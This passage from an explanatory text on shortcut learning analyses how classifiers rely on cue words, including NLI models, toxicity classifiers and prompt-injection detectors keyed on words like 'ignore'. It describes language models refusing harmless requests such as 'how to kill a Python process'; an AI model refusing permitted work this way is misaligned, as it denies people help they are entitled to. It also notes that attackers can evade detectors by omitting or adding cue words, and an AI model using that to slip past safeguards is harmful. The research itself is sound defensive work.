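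The model given both sentences often does use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 SNLI pairs whose labels a cruder model had guessed correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis, and the new one put her in the Sahara. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa gave the new right answer in 73% of cases, but in only 42% of those where the pair had been neutral and the new premise implied the hypothesis.

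Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign. It shows that a model could do well without using the premise, but not that the model actually ignores it. Their experiment doesn't completely rule out reliance on a shortcut, since a network can use the premise and the word "sleeping" can still change its answer when the decision is close.

### Auditing data before training

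Warning signs are still useful, especially if they come before anyone has trained a classifier. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, built a tool called G-AUDIT that ranks the recorded attributes of a medical dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, by how likely they are to become shortcuts. It gives each attribute two scores. The first is utility:

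utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The other score, detectability, measures how well a small network can predict the attribute from the input. The two scores roughly correspond to predictivity and availability, and an attribute is a serious risk only if both are high.

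In a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the riskiest attributes were the year and the image height and width. Height had a utility of 0.050 and a detectability of 0.887, compared with 0.035 and 0.112 for the patient's age. Skin colour was fairly detectable, at 0.424, but had a utility of zero. The researchers had resized every photograph to the same square, so the small network must have recognised the original height from something else, perhaps the look of a particular camera. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), a report on the tool's publication, describes how this can happen when one clinic treats mostly high-risk patients, another is a general practice, and they use different cameras.

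The scores don't show how much harm an attribute could do. To estimate this, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial mark that was as informative as the real attribute and perfectly visible, then tested on images where the mark pointed to the wrong label. AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and their correlation with the label rarely reverses completely.

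An attribute can rank high without being a shortcut. In intensive care records, ventilator use was highly detectable, but patients on ventilators are often more seriously ill, so ventilator use is a reasonable input for a model that predicts deaths. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to medical experts to judge which attributes are shortcuts. The tool is also limited to attributes that someone has recorded. The skin audit did not include rulers, for example, although one of the two clinics often put them in its photographs.

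An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used results from hundreds of trained models to show that the screening reliably finds nearly invisible marks that bias a network. This is good evidence that the scores identify real risks, but finding out whether a particular classifier has taken the shortcut requires testing that classifier.

### Errors where the cue and the label conflict

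The easiest of these tests needs only labelled examples. A developer who suspects that a prompt-attack detector relies on "ignore" can compare its false alarm rates on harmless messages with and without the word. Suppose it flags 30 of 100 harmless messages that contain "ignore" (30%) and 8 of 400 that don't (2%), which is what reliance on the word would produce. The comparison excludes real attacks because they make up a larger share of the messages with "ignore", so even a perfect detector would flag those messages more often if attacks were included.

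The gap could still have another cause. Harmless messages with "ignore" may also contain "instructions", and the detector may be reacting to that word instead. Some may be articles that quote an attack, which are hard to classify whatever features the detector uses.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used this kind of comparison to screen ten suspected cues in BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI. All ten passed for both models, but when the researchers then edited the cues out of the text, they confirmed only 15 of the 20 combinations of cue and model.

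### Scrambling

A stronger test is to scramble the cue across examples, as Shah and colleagues did. If accuracy drops, the network was using the cue.

This works well for a column of numbers, but a word is harder to move, because putting "not" into a random sentence changes its meaning. The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, by Elazar and colleagues, avoids this problem by replacing a whole part of the input. It pairs a hypothesis with a premise from another example chosen at random, so "The other men were shuffled around" might get the premise "The dog barked". The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so the right answer is "neutral". The test uses only pairs for which the model originally gave a different answer, and counts how often that answer changes. If the model decides from the hypothesis alone, its answer will never change.

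Swapping the premise is less simple than deleting it, but the model still receives ordinary sentences. With the premise deleted, the input would be unlike anything in the model's training, and its answer might reflect only that. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swaps by hand in each of ten datasets, and the right answer changed as expected in 92–100% of them, depending on the dataset.

One study found that reliance on part of the input depends mainly on the dataset, and that models don't always use the spurious correlations in their training data. When GPT-3 learned the tasks from examples in its prompt, adding more examples improved its accuracy but made it rely less on that part of the input, a change that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

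A high score on this test doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose a model predicts that the hypothesis follows from the premise whenever the two share many words. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so the model changes its answer and scores well, even though it uses the premise only to count matching words. Detecting this shortcut requires a change that removes the word overlap but keeps the meaning.

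### Editing the cue out

A counterfactual edit removes a cue without changing the correct label, so a model that relies only on core features should give the same answer. Writing these edits by hand is slow, and someone has to think of the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava automated both finding the cue and writing the edits.

The researchers began with 5,000 MNLI pairs. The language model GPT-4o read them in small batches, without labels, and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. One such rule is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 were left after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty rules.

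The next step was to find the rules with a link to a label. The measure was the odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the cue in pairs with the label / odds of the cue in all other pairs

An odds ratio of 1 means no link between a rule and a label. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 combinations, and at the usual 5% level about 26 would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests, required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeated the test on the 30% of pairs they had set aside. They merged rules that tended to be true of the same pairs and kept the ten with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision.

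GPT-4o then rewrote pairs that contained a cue, changing as little as possible. The rule itself confirmed that the cue had gone. Qwen3-32B judged the label of the new pair without seeing the old label, and the pipeline rejected the edit if the two labels differed. For each accepted edit, the researchers measured the change in the model's probability for the label linked to the cue:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

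A cue counted as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. Finding the cues and generating the edits cost about $10 in language model fees.

### What BERT and RoBERTa used

BERT met these criteria for nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa for six. Each model met them for the same cues in all three of its training runs. The table shows the average falls for BERT, in percentage points.

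| Cue | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Fall | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
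| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| An absolute word in each sentence, only one of them negative | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
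| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The ten cues cover only three kinds of feature. Three measure word overlap, one measures length, and six involve negative or absolute words. RoBERTa relied on cues of all three kinds, and the cues that only BERT used are narrow combinations of negative or absolute words. So the result doesn't mean that RoBERTa is immune to negation as a shortcut.

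The difference between the models still looks real. Both were tested with the same edits, and removing the combination of "is" and "no" left RoBERTa's probabilities almost unchanged on average over 78 pairs. An audit of the data could not have predicted this difference, because both models were trained on the same dataset.

The cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one for which neither model met the criteria. A strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this result as a sign of that, but this cue is a poor example. Its reported statistics are consistent with it appearing in just six of the roughly 1,500 pairs set aside for replication, five of them contradictions. A model that saw so few examples of the cue would be unlikely to learn it.

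It isn't clear that BERT ignored the cue, either. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than removing two of the cues that passed the test did. But the pipeline produced only 27 usable edits for this cue, and by the paper's own calculation, a test that small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Ravuru and Srivastava still think the models probably don't use the cue, but it is fairer to say only that reliance has not been shown. Settling the question would take at least three times as many edits.

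### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on film reviews, expecting it to find no shortcuts. They used BERT and two collections, SST-2 (short excerpts) and IMDB (much longer reviews). The statistical screening again selected ten cues for each collection, each a list of strong words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Thirteen of the twenty cues appeared often enough to test. None counted as used, and the average change in probability was only 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

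The paper gives two inconsistent explanations for this. According to the main text, sentiment words correlate with the label "because they are what the task measures", but in an appendix they are correlations "that models have learned to ignore". A model that ignored words like "terrible" and "excellent" would struggle to classify film reviews.

The requirements for an edit explain the result better. An edit has to remove "terrible" but leave the review negative, so something else must express the dislike. Suppose a simple classifier has a weight of 3 towards "negative" on both "terrible" and "dreadful", and no bias. It gives "a terrible film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the edit produces "a dreadful film", the probability is still 0.95 and Δp is zero, although the classifier relies entirely on such words. Deleting the word would lower the probability to 0.5, but the pipeline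 would reject that edit because "a film" is not a negative review. The instructions to GPT-4o did forbid simple synonyms, but any wording that keeps the review negative gives the classifier something legitimate to respond to, and a long review usually contains other strong words.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Erasing the directions linked to eight of the IMDB word lists from BERT's internal activations cut its accuracy on IMDB from 92% to 72%. The erasure probably removed more than the listed words, but the drop would be surprising if BERT ignored them. We would expect the null result if BERT follows the sentiment of a review however the reviewer expresses it, in which case strong words are a legitimate cue. These tests used a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than the results on MNLI.

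The toxicity test raises the opposite problem. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" from a collection of online comments lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest fall of any cue. The pipeline counted these words as an exploited spurious feature, even though insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. A large Δp can prove that a model uses a feature, but a person still has to judge whether the model should use it.

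### What an edit leaves uncertain

Cues often occur together, and by default the pipeline removes them together. One MNLI hypothesis was that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because no one knows" the style. The edit removed four cues by changing this to say that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". The pipeline attributes the whole change in probability to each of the four, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. In the toxicity test, all ten cues passed for BERT when the edits removed them together, but interjections no longer passed when the edits targeted one cue at a time.

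The same example shows that a cue can remain even when the code reports that it has gone. "Cannot" is a negation, but it isn't on the rule's list of negative words. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "no", the test will understate BERT's reliance on negation.

An edit can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Suppose that one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and that a model that uses no shortcut lowers its probability of "contradicts" from 90% to 30% each time. Its average fall across all the edits would be 6 points, twice the threshold. This probably isn't why BERT failed on the three cues that RoBERTa passed, since RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and its probabilities should have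 fallen too. But the comparison can't rule out this explanation for the six cues that both models used. A developer can check by rewriting the same texts just as heavily while leaving the cue in. If the probability falls as much as before, the rewriting is responsible.

Finally, the pipeline can test only cues that can be written as a line of code. That covers words, lengths and counts, but not a writer's style or the topic of a text. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the safety section, for instance, it found that apologies were associated with preferred answers. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed the statistical screening. The researchers could not tell whether those answers contain no surface cues or only cues that their rules can't express.

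## What do dominant features do to false positives and false negatives?

A developer who knows that a classifier uses a cue can work out which mistakes to expect. Suppose a prompt-attack detector flags every message that contains "ignore" and no others. Its false positives are the harmless messages that contain the word, and its false negatives are the attacks that don't.

Some cues point to the negative class instead, such as the coloured patches beside benign lesions in the skin cancer photographs that Le and colleagues studied. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion will miss cancers that have a patch beside them. It is also more likely to mistake a benign lesion without a patch for cancer.

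For a detector that relies entirely on one cue, the errors are as follows:

| Input | Cue points to "attack" | Cue points to "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, cue present | False positive | Correct |
| Harmless, cue absent | Correct | False positive |
| Attack, cue present | Correct | False negative |
| Attack, cue absent | False negative | Correct |

An attacker can exploit either kind of cue, by leaving out a word that points to "attack" or adding one that points to "harmless".

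Most detectors rely on a cue only partly. Let c be the share of harmless messages that contain the cue. If the detector flags a share f₁ of those and a share f₀ of the other harmless messages, its false positive rate is

f = c·f₁ + (1 − c)·f₀

In an earlier example, a detector flagged 30% of harmless messages containing "ignore" and 2% of those without it. If a fifth of harmless messages contain the word, the overall false positive rate is 7.6%. At a help desk where two-fifths of harmless messages contain it, the rate rises to 13.2%, even though the detector is unchanged. Overall recall is likewise a weighted average of recall on attacks with the cue and recall on attacks without it.

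### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Let p be the share of messages that are attacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Correctly flagged attacks make up pr of all messages, and wrongly flagged harmless messages make up (1 − p)f, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose "ignore" appears in 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless messages, and the detector flags exactly the messages that contain it. The table shows what happens when the same detector is given different messages.

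| Situation | Attacks | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 90% | 2% | 98% | 94% |
| Attacks are rare | 1% | 90% | 2% | 31% | 98% |
| More harmless messages use the word | 1% | 90% | 6% | 13% | 94% |
| Many attackers also avoid the word | 1% | 50% | 6% | 8% | 94% |

In the second row, 10,000 messages would include 100 attacks. The detector flags 90 of them, along with 198 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Accuracy rises from 94% to 98% even though precision falls sharply, because the detector classifies harmless messages correctly more often than attacks, and nearly all of the messages are now harmless.

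Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms separates the effect of rarity from the effect of the cue:

correct flags per false alarm = p / (1 − p) × r / f

The first factor depends only on how common attacks are. The second, r/f, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an attack than a harmless message. It starts at 45 in this example. Raising f from 2% to 6% divides it by 3, while lowering recall from 90% to 50% divides it by only 1.8. If 1% of messages are attacks and recall stays at 90%, the detector reaches 90% precision only if "ignore" appears in no more than about one in a thousand harmless messages. The same calculation applies to detectors of AI-written text wherever people write most of the text.

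*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, searched a month of comments, issues and proposed code changes for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt attacks. Excluding text from AI review tools and the code's owners left 123 matches, of which 116 were false positives, a precision of about 6%. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "return exactly". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that filters or detects attacks. A phrase list isn't a neural classifier, but it relies entirely on cues, so the cues must have caused these errors. It also misses attacks that use other words or other languages.

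Positives were even rarer in the data behind *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), which came from a public contest to attack an email assistant. Only 0.81% of submissions in the first phase and 0.34% in the second fully succeeded. A detector that flagged 90% of the successful ones and 2% of the rest would have a precision of 27% in the first phase and 13% in the second. Every submission was an attempted attack, so these shares don't show how common attacks are in ordinary email.

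### Why moving the threshold helps little

Raising the threshold does little to reduce false positives if one cue supplies most of the score. The earlier detector has a bias of −3, a weight of 5 on "ignore" and a weight of 0.2 on each of five other words. Messages without "ignore" get logits from −3 to −2, or probabilities from 0.05 to 0.12. Messages with it get logits from 2 to 3, or probabilities from 0.88 to 0.95. Every threshold between 0.12 and 0.88 therefore produces the same decisions.

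A threshold of 0.92 would change some decisions, but only on the basis of the five weak words. Suppose that, among messages with "ignore", these words are as common in harmless messages as in attacks. A threshold that drops half of the correctly flagged attacks would also drop half of the false alarms. Both r and f would halve, so r/f and precision would stay the same. Lowering the threshold to catch attacks without "ignore" would also flag more harmless messages, because the detector can't distinguish those attacks from harmless messages without the word.

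*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how much changing the threshold can help. Shire and Kim trained three prompt-attack detectors: a linear model using single words and word pairs, DistilBERT, and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. On test data from the same source as the training data, DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. Its F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.988.

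The researchers then tried 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and the design of AI instructions. They took 872 from public collections of instructions and conversations and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. DeBERTa flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones the researchers wrote. In one training run, 63% of all 1,472 prompts scored 0.1 or less, 32% scored 0.9 or more, and about 5% scored in between.

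Shire and Kim trained each of the three detectors five times and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No threshold kept F1 at or above 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the public prompts. DeBERTa's lowest flagging rate while keeping F1 at or above 0.95 averaged 23%. The best threshold on validation data varied from 0.01 to 0.904 between runs, but performance hardly changed, as one would expect when few scores lie in the middle.

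A network trained until its loss is near zero tends to give extreme scores whatever features it uses, so two clusters of scores don't prove that a single cue is responsible. Shire and Kim hypothesise that the detectors rely on surface features shared by attacks and security questions, but they did not test this with attribution or probes. In one suggestive result, a set of handwritten keyword rules matched only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set but 23% of the harmless security prompts. For those keywords r/f is about 0.15, so among these attacks and harmless prompts a match would be evidence against an attack.

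The researchers chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so how much they reduce precision in practice depends on how common they are. Suppose 1% of messages are attacks and the detector catches 98% of them. It also flags 31% of harmless security-related messages and 1.2% of other harmless messages. Precision is then 40% if 1% of harmless messages are about security, 19% if 10% are, and 6% if half are, as might happen on a forum for security engineers.

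### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

The best-documented false positives of this kind involve words for groups of people. Perspective, a service from the Google unit Jigsaw, scores online comments for toxicity. An early version gave high scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay". In 2018, Dixon and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training data, where some identity words appeared disproportionately in toxic comments, especially short ones. The model therefore learned to treat those words as signs of toxicity.

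*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of Perspective on 77,000 artificial sentences. The sentences were made by inserting 50 identity terms into simple templates, half clearly toxic and half clearly harmless. Because every term went into the same templates, differences in score between terms are causal evidence of each term's effect, although the sentences are much simpler than real comments.

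One of their measures is the probability that a toxic sentence without a given word scores higher than a harmless sentence with it. For a good classifier, this probability would be close to 1.

| Word | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. But when both sentences contained the word, the toxic one scored higher 98% of the time. The word had raised the scores of both harmless and toxic sentences without making them much harder to tell apart. A higher threshold just for sentences with this word would have worked well, but no single threshold could work for all sentences.

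A few words, such as "straight", lowered the scores instead. A toxic sentence containing "straight" scored higher than a harmless sentence without it 94% of the time, compared with almost 100% for "gay". At some thresholds, the classifier would therefore miss toxic sentences about straight people.

Borkan and colleagues also released CivilComments, a dataset of 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels. About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. If a rule flagged every comment with such a mention, 72% of the comments it flagged would not be toxic. If the mention were the only information available, a classifier should raise the logit for toxicity by about 1.5. But a classifier also has the rest of the comment, including any insults, so it should probably give the mention much less weight.

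Evidence from naturally occurring text is harder to interpret, because texts that mention a group differ in other ways too. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective to score text from a language model. "Gay" appeared in 4.1% of the texts that scored above 0.5 but in only 0.7% of all texts. One researcher read 50 random examples and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. So the word is associated with errors, but some of the gap could be because the language model wrote more toxic text about gay people.

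The same cue can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries and reports that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five flagged too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a positive way. They also missed too much implicit hate, such as a claim that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. Reliance on identity terms could explain why they missed these messages, but a classifier that ignored such terms might miss the messages too, because implicit hate also lacks insults and threats.

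Newer systems still have trouble with reclaimed language. Earlier classifiers were more likely to label a text hateful if it contained a slur or identity term, whatever the context, according to the review of past work in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Platforms are now replacing Perspective with large language models that follow a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four specialised moderation systems on reclaimed and derogatory uses of three slurs. No system reliably agreed with the labels given by members of the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. These errors may not be pure shortcut learning, because a slur, unlike the word "gay", is real evidence that a comment is hateful, and the system has to work out from the context when to discount it.

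### Trigger words in prompt-attack detectors

Ordinary words such as "ignore" cause false alarms in prompt-attack detectors, as identity terms do in toxicity classifiers. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure these false alarms. They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in harmless prompts, then used GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers to remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words.

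The table converts some of their accuracy figures into false positive rates and recall:

| Detector | False positives, NotInject | False positives, other harmless prompts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| Deepset | 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |

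Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Random guessing, which Li and Liu compare these results with, therefore isn't a useful standard. Llama Guard 3 comes close to never flagging anything, and it catches only 28% of attacks.

Trigger words also can't explain most of the first three detectors' errors, since these detectors flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) excluded Deepset and Fmops from its comparison as unusable. Both flagged every harmless passage of software documentation in the test, and Fmops flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today." ProtectAIv2 is a better example of reliance on trigger words, since it flagged three times as many prompts in NotInject as elsewhere. This is still only an association, because NotInject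 doesn't include the same prompts with the trigger words replaced.

Li and Liu came closer to showing a cause when they built their own detector, InjecGuard. They gave a trained version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. Because each token was the only text present, it must have caused the classification, although a single token is unlike any normal message. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. False positives on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%.

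This is good evidence that the link between trigger words and attacks in the training data had caused many of the false alarms. The size of the drop is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training prompts and NotInject, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. When the researchers had earlier added 435 training examples to cover formats such as emails and web pages, recall rose from 70% to 76%, but false positives on NotInject also rose, from 25% to 36%.

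Some newer guards, which are classifiers that screen the messages going into or out of a language model, do much better on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report false positive rates by number of trigger words:

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
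| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 113 prompts. Granite Guardian's increase from 2 false positives to 12 is unlikely to be chance, but WildGuard's increase from 1 to 3 could easily be. A model with no false positives on these prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. Errors were more common in prompts with more trigger words, but the extra words may not be the cause, because the prompts with three trigger words differ from those with one and may be harder in other ways.

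A guard can also have a low false positive rate because it rarely flags anything. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", the largest version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, compared with 12% for LLaDA-Guard and 23% for WildGuard. But ShieldGemma's average F1 on six benchmarks that include unsafe material was 0.36, while the other two guards scored about 0.85.

Lek and colleagues also ran a matched experiment, which does show a cause. They had the guards judge each of 250 safe responses twice, once after a safe prompt and once after an unsafe one. The verdict should have stayed the same, but the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The experiment changed the whole prompt, so it doesn't show which words were responsible.

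### Probes and the form of a request

Probes on a large language model's activations can wrongly flag harmless requests that contain trigger words, even though the activations reflect the context of each word. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, such as "How to kill a Python process".

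The researchers take this as evidence that the probes rely on trigger words, but they report no comparison with similar questions that lack those words. "How to kill a Python process" has the same form as many harmful requests, so the probes might be responding to "How to" as much as to "kill".

Their other experiments suggest that a request's form matters more. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in four sets of harmful requests but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the edited requests from two of the sets without changing their meaning, the probes flagged only 0–17%.

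These edits are causal evidence that something about the wording produced the false positives even after the dangerous words were removed, but they don't isolate one cue. The instructions for the first edit encouraged similar-sounding replacements, and one suggested example turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some of the edited requests may themselves have been odd. The second edit changed vocabulary and style as well as sentence structure. The probes also missed many harmful requests from datasets they had not trained on, so raising the threshold to avoid these false positives would make them miss even more.

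### Attribution in wrong predictions

If one cue causes many false positives, attribution for those predictions should be concentrated on it. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this pattern in a RoBERTa model trained on 20,000 comments from CivilComments. On 4,000 test comments, the model had an accuracy of 94%, but its precision and recall were both 62%, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. A model that never flagged anything would have been 92% accurate, since only 316 of the comments were toxic. The same recall and false positive rate would have given 95% precision on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

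The researchers examined selected predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients. In false positives, attribution was concentrated on a single word, often a swear word or a political term. In false negatives, it was weak and spread over many words. One false positive was a sarcastic comment that Hillary Clinton enjoyed looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". The false negatives tended to be indirect or rhetorical attacks without an obvious insult.

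This fits a model that flags comments that contain a strong word and misses those that don't. But the weak attribution in false negatives partly follows from how the methods work. A missed comment has a low logit, so if the baseline's logit is low too, attribution scores that satisfy completeness must have a small sum. This doesn't explain why the scores are spread over many words, but the study gives no figures for that spread.

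Dhara and Sheth describe attribution in correctly flagged comments as spread over several words, but in their SHAP example a few words dominate, so concentrated attribution may not distinguish false positives from correct flags. They chose cases in which the model was confident and did not edit the comments, so the study associates single words with false positives but does not show that those words caused the errors. Replacing "deplorable" and scoring the comment again would be a simple way to test this.

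### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Language models make a similar mistake when they refuse a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill time on a long flight. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used attribution to find words that might trigger such refusals in 25 models. For each model, they trained a small DeBERTa classifier to predict which prompts the model would refuse. They then used integrated gradients to score each token's influence on the classifier, and divided the score by how common the token is in English so that words like "the" would not dominate.

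GPT-4o-mini then wrote new harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring tokens from each earlier prompt. The researchers kept the prompts that the stand-in predicted the model would refuse, and tested them on the model itself. The resulting benchmark, OverBench, has 450,000 prompts. Gemma models refused the most and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused the least. Refusals fell with model size among Llama models but rose among Gemma and Qwen models.

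Testing new prompts on the real model is useful because attribution here explains only the stand-in. But the refusal rates don't apply to ordinary harmless requests, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to fail. The method also doesn't separate the effect of a word from the effect of the prompt's subject. One of the top tokens for Gemma and Qwen models was "sneak", and a prompt built around that word will often be about doing something in secret. To show that the word itself causes refusals, the researchers would have to replace it in the same prompt with a more neutral one, such as "slip", and check whether the model then answers.

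## How much performance is lost on new kinds of data?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut may lose nothing on new data, or it may lose a third of its accuracy. It depends on how often the cue still points to the right label. Take a prompt-attack detector that uses the word "ignore". Cue and label agree in attacks that contain the word and in harmless messages that don't, and they conflict in all other messages. Suppose the detector is 99% right where they agree and 60% right where they conflict. If a is the share of messages where they agree, then

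accuracy = 0.99a + 0.60(1 − a)

| Messages where cue and label agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 64% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. A standard test set has the same mix as the training data, so the developer normally sees only the first row. A detector that ignored the cue and was 94% right on every kind of message would score three points lower on that test, so a developer who chose by test score would choose the detector with the shortcut. The detector that ignored the cue would still do better on any data where agreement drops below 87%.

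Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the classifier does worst, doesn't depend on the mix. Here there are four combinations, or groups. If the detector is right on 60% of messages in each conflict group, its worst-group accuracy is 60% in all three rows. If it is right on 80% of harmless messages with "ignore" but only 40% of attacks without it, its worst-group accuracy is 40%, even though the average over conflicts is still 60% when the two groups are the same size. More cues mean more groups. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, score toxicity classifiers on 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities.

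Someone must already suspect the cue and label it to form the groups. The worst group is also often very small. A test set of 1,000 messages with 5% conflicts might have 25 in each conflict group, so one mistake would change a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Accuracy on new messages can also fall below worst-group accuracy, because the new messages can be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue.

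### Scanners that leave a fingerprint

In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. One system had a much higher share of pneumonia cases than the other. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Networks could also identify which system an X-ray came from almost without error.

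Performance can drop between hospitals for many reasons, since patients, machines and labelling habits all differ. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, isolated one cause by varying only the link between scanner and disease. Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into the body and record the sound waves that tissue gives off when it absorbs the light. They compared four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own pattern of noise, laser energy or sensor faults. One scanner had several broken sensors, and in another every eighth sensor recorded its signal slightly too early.

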